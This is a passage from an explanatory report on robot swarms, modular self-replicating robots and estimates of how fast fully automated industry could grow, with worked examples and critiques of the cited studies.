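Shortening the radio range reduces congestion, because distant parts of the swarm can use the same channel at once. The communication load on each robot then depends on how many neighbours it has rather than the size of the swarm. But messages have to pass from robot to robot, which causes delays. If each hop covers 10 metres and takes a tenth of a second, a warning takes ten seconds to cross a kilometre. A drone flying at 8 metres per second travels 80 metres in that time.

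Position errors can also build up. A robot that tracks its position by measuring its own movement will be about 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres if its heading is wrong by one degree. Satellite navigation prevents this, but it rarely works indoors, and the receiver on one group of swarm boats was accurate only to within 3 metres. That may be accurate enough for keeping a loose flock together, but not for docking.

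Robots can instead map their surroundings and locate themselves on the map as they go, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). A swarm also has to merge the maps of many robots, and if it mistakes one corridor for another, it can put a whole section of the map in the wrong place. According to Kegeleirs and Birattari, SLAM for swarms has only recently begun to work, and only in highly structured conditions. Many laboratories avoid the problem by putting up printed markers or using the ceiling lights as landmarks, but all the robots get lost if someone covers the markers or changes the lights.

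Small robots also have small batteries. Refis and colleagues put current operating times at 40 to 120 minutes, although some very simple robots, such as Kilobots, last much longer. If a robot works for 40 minutes and then recharges for 80, it works a third of the time, so keeping 100 robots working takes 300 robots and 200 charging places. A bigger battery adds weight, which takes more energy to move. A self-replicating swarm would have to build charging stations as well as robots.

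### Faulty and hostile robots

A swarm can usually lose a robot without harm, but a robot that keeps running and sends false information can do much more damage. Kilobots, for instance, count hops from a seed robot that transmits 0. If a faulty Kilobot far away also transmits 0, its neighbours will adopt 1, their neighbours 2, and so on across a whole region, until the false numbers meet the true ones.

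Engineers call a swarm robot Byzantine if it spreads false information, whether by accident or on purpose. One defence is to take the median of several reports. If three neighbours report temperatures of 19, 20 and 90 degrees, the median is 20 and the outlier has no effect. This works only while most reports are accurate, so an attacker can defeat it by adding enough robots to the swarm. Researchers have proposed blockchains (shared records that are hard to alter) as a further defence, but Kegeleirs and Birattari still consider robust, field-tested security an open problem. An enemy could also capture a robot and read its memory, though each robot holds only a fragment of the swarm's data.

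Spare robots protect a swarm only against faults that affect robots separately. If each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of breaking down in a given hour, the swarm loses one robot an hour on average, with little effect. But the robots usually run the same program, and a bug in it can stop all 100 at once. Refis and colleagues count this as a single point of failure, like a shared charging station or server. Their example of a server is the Robotarium, a swarm laboratory that researchers can use remotely. It tracks all its robots centrally, and the experiment stops if the tracking fails.

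### Predicting the group from its rules

Before relying on a swarm, an operator needs to know what the whole group will do, and this is hard to work out from the rules for one robot. Checking every possibility quickly becomes impossible as the swarm grows. If each robot can be in ten states, two robots have 100 combined states and twenty have 10²⁰. If the robots are interchangeable, an analyst can just count how many are in each state, which leaves about 10 million cases for twenty robots. But these counts don't show which robot is where, so the analyst can't use them to rule out a collision.

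Manuele Brambilla and colleagues developed a way to check a swarm's design before writing the robots' software. The designer first specifies a property, such as a 95% probability that the robots will gather within ten minutes. A computer checks whether a mathematical model of the swarm has this property, and the designer then writes software to match the model. This proves only that the model has the property, so the designer still has to show that real robots behave like the model.

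Researchers often test a swarm by running it at several sizes and switching off a few robots to see whether it still works. Kegeleirs and Birattari warn against concluding too much from these tests, since recent work has found limits to growth even in swarms designed to scale. Regulators are also cautious. Drones are already good enough for aerial surveillance, but flying a swarm of them typically requires an exemption from aviation rules, and the requirements vary considerably between countries.

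### How much central control is acceptable

Supporters of strict decentralisation argue that a central computer makes a swarm fragile and limits its size. The computer has to plan paths that keep every pair of robots apart, and the number of pairs rises from 28 with eight robots to 2,016 with 64. Some centrally controlled systems simplify the planning by moving one robot at a time, which leaves most of the robots idle.

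Kegeleirs and Birattari, who accept some central control, point out that industry often sees strictly decentralised swarms as impractical compared with powerful central systems. Birattari co-wrote the 2014 article they cite for the standard definition, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

Much of the disagreement is about what the central computer does and how often. If it steers every robot all the time, they all stop when it fails, but robots that only need it to assign their destinations can probably finish the job without it.

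FloatForm, a system of small robotic boats that an MIT team published in 2026, takes this second approach. Gordon, in *Tiny robot boats build floating structures*, MIT's own account, describes square boats 21 centimetres across with four thrusters and magnets on every side. In an indoor tank, eight boats gathered from random positions, latched together, separated, formed a different shape, and crossed the pool as one vessel. Each run took four to eight minutes. The work is divided like this:

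| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Assign each boat a place in the target shape | Central planner |
| Estimate position, heading and speed | Each boat |
| Steer to the shape and avoid collisions | Each boat, using its neighbours' positions |
| Plot a course for the joined boats | One planner for the whole structure |
| Work out how hard to push in the joined vessel | Each boat |

The boats steered by potential fields, each calculating a pull towards the target and a push away from its neighbours. These can cancel out before a boat reaches the right spot, leaving a hole in the grid. In *Distributed Motion Planning with Safety Guarantees for Self-Reconfiguring Robotic Boats*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that potential fields alone could not produce the perfect square grid needed for docking, so assigning places centrally was essential. Assigning places is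 much easier than planning every movement. Eight boats can fill eight places in 40,320 ways, but standard methods find the best one without trying them all, and they work easily for hundreds of boats.

Adding robots can make a swarm less reliable when a task needs every robot. FloatForm completed its missions without human help in 90% of trials with four boats and 70% with eight. There were only ten trials, but a drop would not be surprising, because every boat has a place to fill and there are no spares. If four boats succeed 90% of the time and boats fail independently, eight should succeed 0.9², or 81%, of the time, and 64 only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. This is a crude estimate, and a boat that briefly lost its position could rejoin on its own. The team has simulated 64 boats, but a simulation can't establish how often 64 sets of real thrusters and magnets would work.

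In their follow-up work, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues replaced the potential fields with short-term planning. Each boat plans a path a little way ahead, exchanges plans with the others, and adjusts its own. A safety filter on board then limits how fast it may approach another boat. For two boats heading straight at each other, the limit for each is

v = γ (r² − d²) / 4r

where r is the distance between their centres, d is the smallest distance allowed, and γ is a constant (a larger γ permits a faster approach). With an illustrative γ of 1 per second and d of 30 centimetres, each boat may approach at 8 centimetres per second when they are 50 centimetres apart, at 2.3 when they are 35 apart, and not at all at 30. The boats reduce d when it is time to dock. In theory this rules out collisions, but only if the boats know where they are and move as commanded, so positioning errors matter here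 too.

A central coordinator still chose the shape and assigned the places. The planning method also requires every boat to exchange plans with every other, which means 6 pairs for the four real boats tested and 300 for the 25 in the largest simulation. The original FloatForm needed only neighbours' positions. All messages between the boats go through one Wi-Fi router, so communication is much less distributed than the calculations. The router is arguably a more serious weakness than the central coordinator, because the boats need it all the time.

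Gonzalez-Garcia says the FloatForm boats are too small to work in very rough water, and moving them outdoors would require stronger latches and a replacement for the tank's ultrasonic positioning. Steven Ceron, a University of Michigan roboticist who was not involved in FloatForm, expects that such robots could work in open water in the near future, which seems optimistic given these limits.

### What people call a swarm in 2026

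Most investment in "swarm robots" goes to warehouses and other logistics sites, according to a white paper by the Technology Innovation Institute (2026), a research organisation in the United Arab Emirates. The institute argues that these fleets are not really swarms, because one computer coordinates them. It has an interest in the distinction because it develops decentralised swarms itself, but its description fits what operators report. In July 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and introduced an AI model to coordinate its fleet's movement. The total is Amazon's own count and covers several types of robot at more than 300 sites.

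The institute also claims that true swarms have begun to enter use. It cites better computers and new designs, but does not name a customer or site or say how many robots are in use. Its examples of fighting forest fires and mapping floods are hypothetical. This is weak evidence that much has changed since Kegeleirs and Birattari found no commercial swarms a year earlier.

Drone light shows use the most machines, with more than 5,000 drones according to an academic paper by Balázs and colleagues. Every path is fixed before take-off, so the drones make no decisions among themselves.

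Military claims are harder to check. The US military supplied the evidence for the 103 Perdix drones but did not explain who or what controlled them. Hundreds of drones launched together are not a swarm if each has its own pilot. Combat use appears to involve much smaller groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using software from a local company, Swarmer, usually with three drones and at most eight. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones worked out among themselves when each would strike. The reporting was independent, but it relied on the company and on soldiers who used its software.

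In *Comprehensive review of swarm intelligence for space robotics*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) see space swarms moving from designs to operational missions, with debris removal and satellite constellations among the possible uses. NASA's Starling mission launched four small satellites in July 2023. According to NASA, they shared information by radio and adjusted their observations of the upper atmosphere without instructions from the ground. Four is just above the minimum of three that some researchers set for a swarm, but these satellites made some of their own decisions in flight, unlike the thousands of drones in a light show.

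## The view that modular robots can grow into self-replicating ones

Swarm robots can divide work among themselves, but they are all made in factories. Some engineers think modular robots could change this. The best-known groups are those of Hod Lipson (Cornell, then Columbia University), Neil Gershenfeld (Massachusetts Institute of Technology, or MIT), and Gregory Chirikjian (Johns Hopkins University for much of his early work). All three think robots should be made of a few kinds of simple unit that other robots can pick up and join. A robot could then grow by adding units, repair itself by replacing them, and reproduce by assembling a second set.

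### The case for a few shared units

An ordinary robot arm contains motors, bearings, cables, circuit boards and screws of many sizes. A machine that copied the arm would need to handle every part and make every type of joint. To copy a robot made of standard modules, the machine only has to pick up each module, carry it to the right place and attach it. Growth, repair and copying all use these actions, so progress on one helps with the others.

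Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), who work with Lipson, take the idea furthest in *Robot metabolism*. They observe that artificial intelligence lets robots learn new behaviour while their bodies stay as the factory made them. Living things keep taking in material and rebuilding themselves, and they make all their varied proteins from only about 20 amino acids. Wyder and colleagues want robots to do something similar under two conditions. A robot may get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and nothing may come from outside except energy and robots or robot parts. Lipson was already thinking this way in 2005. In Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, he said that robots are usually made to last by making them sturdier, whereas animals last by repairing themselves.

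Gershenfeld's group also argues that building blocks can correct a robot's imprecision. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Kyaw and colleagues, 2025) compares the group's blocks to Lego. A child places bricks inaccurately, but the studs pull them into line. The MIT blocks have a spacing of 6.5 centimetres and tolerate placement errors of about half that. This matters for replication because a robot that had to be more precise than its product would make slightly worse copies of itself, and those would make worse copies still. If the blocks provide the precision, an imprecise robot can build another that is no less precise, as long as the blocks themselves stay accurate.

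One objection, from von Neumann, is that self-replication becomes trivial if the parts are too capable. According to The Engineer, Lipson's answer is that self-replication is a continuum, so robots can start with sophisticated modules and move on to simpler ones. In *Robotic Self-Replication*, Moses and Chirikjian (2020) consider the far end of this continuum, replication from raw materials, and expect 3D printing to help, but for now people still have to make the modules.

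Using simpler modules also creates a problem, because a robot needs more of them and each attachment can fail. If each attachment works 99% of the time, a robot that needs five attachments will be completed about 95% of the time, but one that needs 100 will be completed only about 37% of the time. Wyder and colleagues hope eventually to build robots from millions of microscopic cells. Such a robot would almost certainly contain mistakes, so it would have to find and correct them as it grew. Whether the approach gets beyond a handful of modules may depend on how well robots can do this.

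### Copies from prepared parts

According to The Engineer, only two physical devices could replicate before Lipson's group built its robot in 2005. One joined Lego parts while moving along tracks, and the other was a set of wooden tiles that tumbled into a new arrangement when someone pushed them. The group's robot went further by copying itself in three dimensions. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson, 2005) describes a robot made of cubes that each contained a motor, electromagnets and a small processor. The cubes were about the size of an adult's fist, according to Science News Explores' *Machine Copy*.

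A diagonal cut divides each cube into two halves that can swivel against each other. When one half makes a third of a turn, a face that pointed upwards turns sideways, and any cubes attached to it swing round too. A tower of cubes can therefore bend over like an arm. It switches on an electromagnet to pick up a loose cube, bends to move it into place, and switches the magnet off to release it. A tower of four cubes assembled a second tower of four by repeating these steps.

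The copying took about two and a half minutes. According to the original figure caption, which the blogger pmokeefe (2005) reproduced in *Robotics*, people intervened only to put new cubes at two feeding points. The robot didn't have to search for parts, because each one was where the program expected it. The cubes also had no independent power supply and drew electricity through contacts on the surface of the table, according to *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). By 2007 the group had reported two generations of reproduction in hardware, so a copy had apparently made a copy.

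A cube with its own motor and processor is already a small robot. Chirikjian's group tried to start with simpler parts because these would reveal what limits the hardware. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a robot that assembles six subsystems into an exact working replica of itself. The subsystems lay in a partly structured environment, which the researchers had arranged to make the job easier.

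*Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) describes further work from the same laboratory. A robot without a computer has to rely on its circuits and the layout around it to do the right thing at the right moment. This makes the robot simpler but more dependent on what Zuse called the frame. Using such a robot elsewhere would require taking the layout along, and a growing population would need more and more of it.

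### Copies made of frog cells

The longest line of copies so far is made of living tissue. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues formed cells from developing frogs into small clusters that could move about in a dish. The clusters pushed loose cells together into piles, and the piles became new clusters that looked and moved like the first ones.

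Animals and plants normally reproduce by growing offspring in or on their bodies. These clusters instead reproduce "kinematically", by moving separate pieces into place. Tufts Now's *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021) says that some molecules replicate like this but no other known animal or plant does. A modular robot would also have to replicate this way.

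The team had a supercomputer search for a better shape for the first parents. After months of calculation, it produced a cluster with a mouth-like notch, resembling Pac-Man. According to the University of Vermont's *Team Builds First Living Robots That Can Reproduce*, these parents built children, and the line continued to great-great-grandchildren, the fourth generation of offspring. The university says the new shape greatly increased the number of generations.

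The frog-cell work is the best evidence that copying by collection can continue for several generations, but it is weaker evidence about machines. A loose frog cell is far more capable than any robot module because it contains its own chemistry and genetic instructions. Cells squeezed into a rough pile can still become a working cluster, but five robot modules piled together don't become a working robot. The researchers also had to supply the cells.

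It isn't clear that the clusters are robots. People often call them xenobots, after the frog *Xenopus laevis*, but Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues disagree about the word in *Biological Robots*. Kriegman treats it as another name for reconfigurable organisms, Michael Levin calls a xenobot a proto-organism, and Blackiston avoids the word because he doesn't consider it technical.

### Robots and structures from the same blocks

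Gershenfeld's group wants robots that can build large structures, more robots and larger robots from the same stock of blocks, which the TERMES bricks don't allow. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) presented a design for such a system. Despite the title, the swarms and the replication existed only in simulation.

Each block, or voxel, is an open frame about 10 centimetres across that weighs 65 grams. Its faces are circuit boards that can pass power and data between blocks, and magnets hold neighbouring blocks together. The researchers also made a gripper, two types of motorised joint (an elbow and a wrist), and a block with a battery and controller. They joined these blocks and parts into a robot designed to crawl over a structure like an inchworm, gripping it with one end at a time.

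In the simulation, this robot assembled a copy of itself, but the magnets and the gripper complicated the work. The robot couldn't lay the parts flat and lift the finished copy, because the magnets would have held it down, so it started with a control block and a gripper anchored to the structure and built outwards. The gripper also couldn't hold wrists or other grippers directly, so the robot had to pick up a part it could hold, use that to collect the wrist or gripper, and then put both in place together.

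The real robot could not carry out the plan. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld (2024), in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, explain that the magnetic joints between its modules were too weak. Their new version has solder joints, which heat up to join or release modules, and it did assemble a second robot:

1. A person puts a module at a fixed feeding point, and the robot swings round, picks it up and places it.
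2. The first module contains the new robot's main controller. Once this has power, the new robot can help with its own construction.
3. After each new module arrives, the new robot melts the solder at the joint and lets it cool. This takes about six minutes.
4. Towards the end, the growing robot is out of the builder's reach. It bends down to receive the last two modules, moving out of the way between them so the builder can fetch the next one.

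The finished robot has eight modules (two grippers, two wrists and four elbows), so heating and cooling its seven joints takes at least 42 minutes. The two robots then worked together on a small beam strong enough to hold one of them. A central computer had planned all the movements and sent them to the robots.

In a separate walking test, the robot failed 7.1% of the time, mainly because it couldn't detect a failed step. If each step independently had a 7.1% chance of failing, the robot would complete ten steps in a row only 48% of the time. Self-aligning blocks can correct a foot that lands slightly off target, but they don't help if the robot misses its foothold and keeps walking. Smith and colleagues suggest adding a simple switch to detect missed footholds.

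The group's next robot, from 2025, walks on larger blocks and can carry several at once. Two of these robots built a small bench that held two people. The design allows for robots to eventually assemble each other, but the 2025 work didn't test that. Gershenfeld's group had made much better builders by then, but none of its machines had assembled another robot since the one from 2024.

### When more builders save time

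A robot that can build robots doesn't always finish a job sooner by doing so. Suppose one robot would need W hours for a construction job, and any robot can build a copy in r hours. If all the robots copy themselves k times before they start, there will be 2ᵏ of them, and the total time is

T = k r + W / 2ᵏ

The first term is the time spent copying and the second is the time spent on the job. Another round of copying is worthwhile only if it takes less time than it saves, so r must be less than half the time the job would take with the robots already there. If a copy takes ten hours, the totals in hours are:

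| Robots at the start of the job | 15-hour job | 100-hour job | 1,000-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no copying) | 15 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 60 | 510 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 45 | 270 |
| 8 | 31.9 | 42.5 | 155 |
| 64 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 75.6 |

For the shortest job, making even one copy takes more time than it saves. For the middle job, eight robots are fastest, but they save only two and a half hours over four robots and require twice as many modules. The longest job is long enough to justify 64 robots. If each has eight modules, like the 2024 robot, the 63 copies require 504 modules before the robots can start work.

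The formula assumes that robots never get in each other's way and that twice as many robots finish the job in half the time. This is too optimistic, partly because adding robots can add work. In the 2025 simulations by Smith and colleagues, each robot had to build its own staircase up to the structure.

Distance is another reason. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues considered a robot that builds a cube by fetching blocks one at a time from a corner. A trip to position (x, y, z) and back takes 2(x + y + z) steps, so a cube with sides of m blocks takes 3(m⁴ + m³) steps, or 960 for a side of four and 13,824 for a side of eight. The larger cube has eight times as many blocks but takes more than 14 times as long, because the average trip is longer. Increasing the number of robots in proportion to the side of the cube only keeps the rate of construction from falling.

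Larger robots could help more than extra small ones. A robot that carries a ready-made cube of 64 blocks makes one trip instead of 64. Even if each trip takes four times as long, it carries as much as 16 small robots. The small robots can stay near the supply point and assemble the cubes. In the team's calculations, the rate of construction rose as the structure grew only when there were both more robots and larger ones.

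The researchers' planning software gives each robot three options: work on the structure, build another robot of the same size, or build a larger one. It searches for the sequence with the shortest total time, including the time spent building robots. The best mix of robots depends on the shape. When the researchers simulated building a cone, a finely detailed version needed only one of the largest robots because most of the time went into placing small blocks, while a coarse version justified several. The most efficient swarms did between 9 and 80% more work per robot than a single robot. Even larger swarms built the cone faster, but each robot did less work.

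These are good reasons to want a robot that can build more robots, but they are also reasons for it to stop building them at some point. A swarm that minimised the time for one job would stop copying itself long before it ran out of material. It would keep doubling only if the work kept growing or if somebody had given it the goal of making more robots.

### Growing by absorbing other modules

Wyder and colleagues designed their robots to increase their abilities as they grow. The robots are made of modules called Truss Links, which are bars 28 centimetres long that can stretch to 43. A magnet at each end turns freely and can connect to other magnets from a wide range of angles, so the links don't need precise alignment. Each link has its own batteries, and its materials cost more than $200.

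A single link can only crawl backwards and forwards. In the main experiment, three links joined into a triangle and another three into a star. Both shapes can steer around obstacles. The triangle then absorbed the star to make a flat diamond with a tail, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. Finally, the tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a gentle slope.

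A person steered the links from a keyboard throughout, sometimes by starting prepared movements. Folding the tetrahedron was particularly difficult. The team made 37 attempts while adjusting the surroundings and learning to control the robot. They first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment to the surroundings.

Wyder and colleagues also tested whether links could form these shapes by chance, using 2,000 simulations in which the links moved randomly for 20 minutes. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of runs, partly because the links started close together, but the tetrahedron never appeared. The team argues that it would have appeared with more runs, and that links could therefore grow even if they acted randomly. That may be true in principle, but the tetrahedron's absence from 2,000 runs suggests a probability below about 0.15% per run. The successes on the real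 robot add little support, since a person was steering.

The evidence for repair is better. Robots that broke apart when they fell off the ledge sometimes reassembled themselves, although several attempts failed. In another test, a tetrahedron dropped a walking stick that stood in for a link with a flat battery, and picked up a replacement.

The experiment that came closest to copying used a tetrahedron that already had its walking stick. It stood on a raised platform with a slot, while a star and a triangle crawled underneath and connected. The tetrahedron reached through the slot, lifted the point where they joined, and held it up until the star's two free links reached the other corners of the triangle. It then let go, and the new tetrahedron was crawling away within about ten minutes of the start.

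This took 61 trials to develop. With the final set-up, the team made three tetrahedra in ten attempts. Each had six links and its helper had seven, so none was an exact copy, though a tetrahedron had already picked up a seventh link. More importantly, the new tetrahedra didn't help build others.

### Robotic budding

The most recent demonstration, from October 2026, produced complete copies. In *Robotic Budding*, also from Lipson's laboratory, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built two quite different robots from a single type of module. The three-module "trilobite" has a segmented body and a short tail, and the five-module "seal" has a pair of rear flippers.

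A module consists of two hollow triangular frames connected by two motorised joints. It can lie flat or fold up, and it has its own battery and controller. There are five magnets at each end, and either end can attach to any end of another module. Copying a seal goes like this:

1. Collection: five spare modules lie scattered around the parent. A person watches and tells the parent to step forward, turn left or turn right until it reaches one of them.
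2. Docking: the magnets pull the module into contact. Their pull falls with the fourth power of distance, so it becomes 16 times as strong when the distance halves. The operator only has to get the parts close. The parent then moves on to the next module with the first still attached, and repeats this until it has all five.
3. Folding: the new modules are still flat. They bend at their joints and take on the three-dimensional shape of a seal while attached to the parent.
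4. Separation: the operator starts a prepared sequence in which the parent and offspring move against each other. This breaks the connection between them but leaves the connections within each body intact.

The operator then made the new seal turn several times to show that it could move independently. The trilobite was copied in the same way from three spare modules.

Separation is difficult because permanent magnets cannot be switched off. They must be strong enough to hold the robot together as it walks but weak enough for the robot to pull them apart. The 2005 cubes avoided this problem by using electromagnets, which release a part when the current stops.

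Zhang and colleagues also specify what counts as success. If n is the number of modules in the parent, both robots must end up with n modules connected in the same pattern. This isn't enough on its own, because a flat robot and a folded one can have the same connections. To describe where the material went, they define

σ = (original modules in the parent + collected modules in the offspring) / 2n

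In both demonstrations, the parent kept all its modules and the offspring consisted entirely of new ones, so σ was 1. If a seal and its offspring had exchanged two modules, σ would have been (3 + 3)/10, or 0.6. The team calls the process budding because the parent stays whole, unlike a cell that divides in two.

The results are preliminary, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A person chose every step the robots took toward each module and judged by eye whether it had docked, as the robots had no sensor to confirm this. Each type of robot copied itself once, so the process is possible, but its success rate is unknown. No one has yet tested whether an offspring can copy itself. It has the same hardware as its parent, so there is no obvious reason why it couldn't, but slightly worn joints or a badly seated magnet might matter more in the next generation.

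### How far assembly has got

The demonstrations differ most in who did the steering:

| Work | Feedstock | Who or what controlled it | Copies made | Did a copy make a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zykov and colleagues, 2005 | Motorised cubes at two fixed points | A program, with people replacing the cubes | One robot of four cubes | Apparently, in work reported in 2007 |
| Lee and Chirikjian, 2007 | Six subsystems in a partly structured environment | The robot | One | Not reported |
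| Kriegman and colleagues, 2021 | Loose living frog cells | No outside controller | Many clusters | Yes, up to four generations of offspring |
| Abdel-Rahman and colleagues, 2022 | Blocks, joints and grippers | A central planner, in simulation | None in hardware | No |
| Smith and colleagues, 2024 | Eight modules, fed by hand | A central computer | One | No, but it helped build a beam |
| Wyder and colleagues, 2025 | Robot links that could already crawl | A person | Three near-copies in ten attempts | No |
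| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Three or five scattered modules | A person | One of each type | Not yet tested |

The newest robots, the seals of 2026, needed an operator, while the oldest, the cubes of 2005, copied themselves without one. But the cubes drew power from the table and found every part in a known place. The seals carried batteries and collected modules from wherever they lay. Each group simplified one part of the problem to work on another. No robot has yet found scattered modules by itself and turned them into a copy.

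The individual steps work. Robots have picked up modules, aligned them, joined them firmly, folded them into shape and let them go, and the MIT robot built a partner that could do useful work. Lipson and Gershenfeld are right that a few standard units can reduce copying to assembly. But the units already contained motors and electronics, and in the budding experiment also batteries and controllers. A new seal has ten motors, five batteries and five controllers, and its parent made none of them. Unlike von Neumann's machine, the parent also didn't pass on a description, because each spare module came with its own controller and the operator had the plan.

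Reliability over many copies is almost untested, and small failures would considerably slow a growing population. Suppose every robot tries to copy itself once per period and three attempts in ten succeed, as in the final set-up of Wyder and colleagues. Even if failed attempts did no damage, the population would grow by 30% per period instead of doubling. After ten periods, one robot would have become about 14 rather than 1,024.

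The need for human steering would also limit growth. If a population started with one seal, 512 parents would be collecting modules at once during the tenth doubling, and today's method would require 512 operators. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace the operator with sensor-guided automatic control and to test whether an offspring can reproduce.

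## The view that automated industry will replicate as a whole

The seals that copied themselves in 2026 used motors, batteries and controllers from ordinary factories. Those factories rely on chip plants, refineries, power stations and mines, which rely on machinery from other factories. Together they already make nearly everything they need from raw materials. The main thing they can't make is their workers. If AI and robots replaced the workers, industry as a whole would be a self-replicating system, even if no machine in it could copy itself.

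Supporters of the industrial view start from existing industry, which already starts with ore, rather than from finished modules as Lipson and Gershenfeld do. They ask what would happen if machines took over the work people do in it. This approach doesn't require a chip plant small enough to fit inside a robot, but machines would have to do every job the system needs, from drilling rock to repairing a furnace.

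Davidson and Hadshar (2025) named this idea in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the organisation Forethought. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that individual robots will be able to copy themselves. They expect an "array of actuators" spread over many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because most of today's equipment suits human workers, but other shapes should be more efficient later. Binder (2026) has since used official data on American industry to calculate how fast such a system could grow, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

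### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve rapidly by doing AI research themselves. Physical work is more varied than AI research, and data about it are expensive to collect. Physical work also takes longer to scale up, because developers who have trained a capable AI system can run millions of copies at once, but building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

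In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear phones so that an AI system can see and hear what they do and advise them step by step, while other systems plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual performance would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about ten.

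That is probably too high. Binder considers a similar gap between average and top plants in the third part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He treats only about a third of the gap as closable by AI, because the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error.

Whatever its size, this gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how well people can work. In the second stage, robots and other machines replace human physical labour completely, including the labour of making more robots. Output no longer depends on the number of people, and the system can replicate.

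The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines on the scale of atoms build larger things. Small objects can be quicker to build than large ones, partly because they have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can take in material faster. For example, bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms. This stage is by far the most speculative, and neither Binder's calculation nor the estimates of the first doubling depend on it. Davidson and Hadshar add that people could choose to stop at any stage.

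### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how quickly the first fully automated factories could double in number. Both assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI.

The first compares factories' yearly output with the value of the factories themselves. Davidson and Hadshar put the yearly output of US manufacturing at $2.6 billion and its capital, meaning buildings and equipment, at $5.4 billion. If all the output went into new factories, the existing ones would need 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce their own value again. If each new factory starts work as soon as it is ready, growth compounds and the doubling time falls to about 1.4 years (2.1 times the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69).

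Both dollar figures must be in trillions, not billions. Opportimes' *Manufacturing Industry and GDP in the United States* cites official figures of $2.497 trillion for manufacturing's contribution to the economy in 2021 and $2.794 trillion in 2022, so $2.6 trillion is about right. Manufacturing's capital can't be only $5.4 billion, because CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* gives $579 billion in 2022 for hotels and other accommodation alone. A figure of $5.4 trillion is plausible, since it would be about 16% of the $33.7 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets that American businesses owned that year, according to FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*. The error doesn't affect the estimate, because both figures are wrong by the same factor.

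The second estimate uses a robot's payback time. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year earns its price in 0.42 years, or five months. This is too short to use as a doubling time without corrections, because even if a robot earns enough to buy another one, somebody still has to build the factory that makes it and supply the steel, motors and chips. Davidson and Hadshar therefore consider robots that have to build their own factories from scratch, without human help. They expect the first real doublings to be faster than that, because people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high.

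They conclude that the first doubling would take "on the order of a year", though they write "a few years" in one line of their appendix. Over ten years, a population that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold, while one that doubles every three years grows about tenfold. The arithmetic supports a figure between several months and a few years, and one year is a reasonable guess within that range.

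### Why the doublings might get shorter

If technology stayed the same and nothing ran short, the doubling time would stay constant. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to fall, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more, and a robot that takes half as much effort to make can copy itself in half the time. In the industries they looked at, production typically had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. For robots, they guess one to five times.

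Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Then the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. Twelve doublings, or growth of about 4,000-fold, take 5.6 years instead of 12. If this pattern continued, the population would become infinite at six years, so the pattern must end before then.

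Davidson and Hadshar think energy would limit the number of robots. If each robot needed 100 watts, as a human body does, 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built by 2025. If robots kept getting easier to make up to that limit, the doubling time would fall to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones, and less than a second on aggressive ones. No factory could build anything in less than a second, so the calculation mostly shows that learning curves become unreliable when extended this far.

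They also cite fruit flies, which have brains, can respond to their surroundings, and can double in number within days. On this basis, they suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. But fruit flies eat rich food made by other organisms, which is a much easier feedstock than ore. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy. Their estimate of the first doubling time is much better founded than that of the fastest.

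### Growth in an economy with one industry

Both estimates of the first doubling treat a dollar of any output as a dollar of new factory, but a country can't turn breakfast cereal into cranes. Binder accounts for this by tracking what each industry needs from the others. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, sets out the mathematics, which is easiest to follow in a model with only one industry.

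Imagine an industry that makes a single all-purpose good, which serves both as material and as equipment. It produces x units a year and uses them in three ways:

- It uses up a share a as inputs, such as fuel and materials. This takes ax units.
- It needs b units of equipment for each unit of yearly output, so it owns bx units. A share d of the equipment wears out each year, and replacing it takes dbx units.
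- It adds the rest to its equipment. If the equipment grows at a rate g, this takes gbx units.

These uses must add up to total output:

x = ax + dbx + gbx

Dividing by x and rearranging gives

g = (1 − a)/b − d

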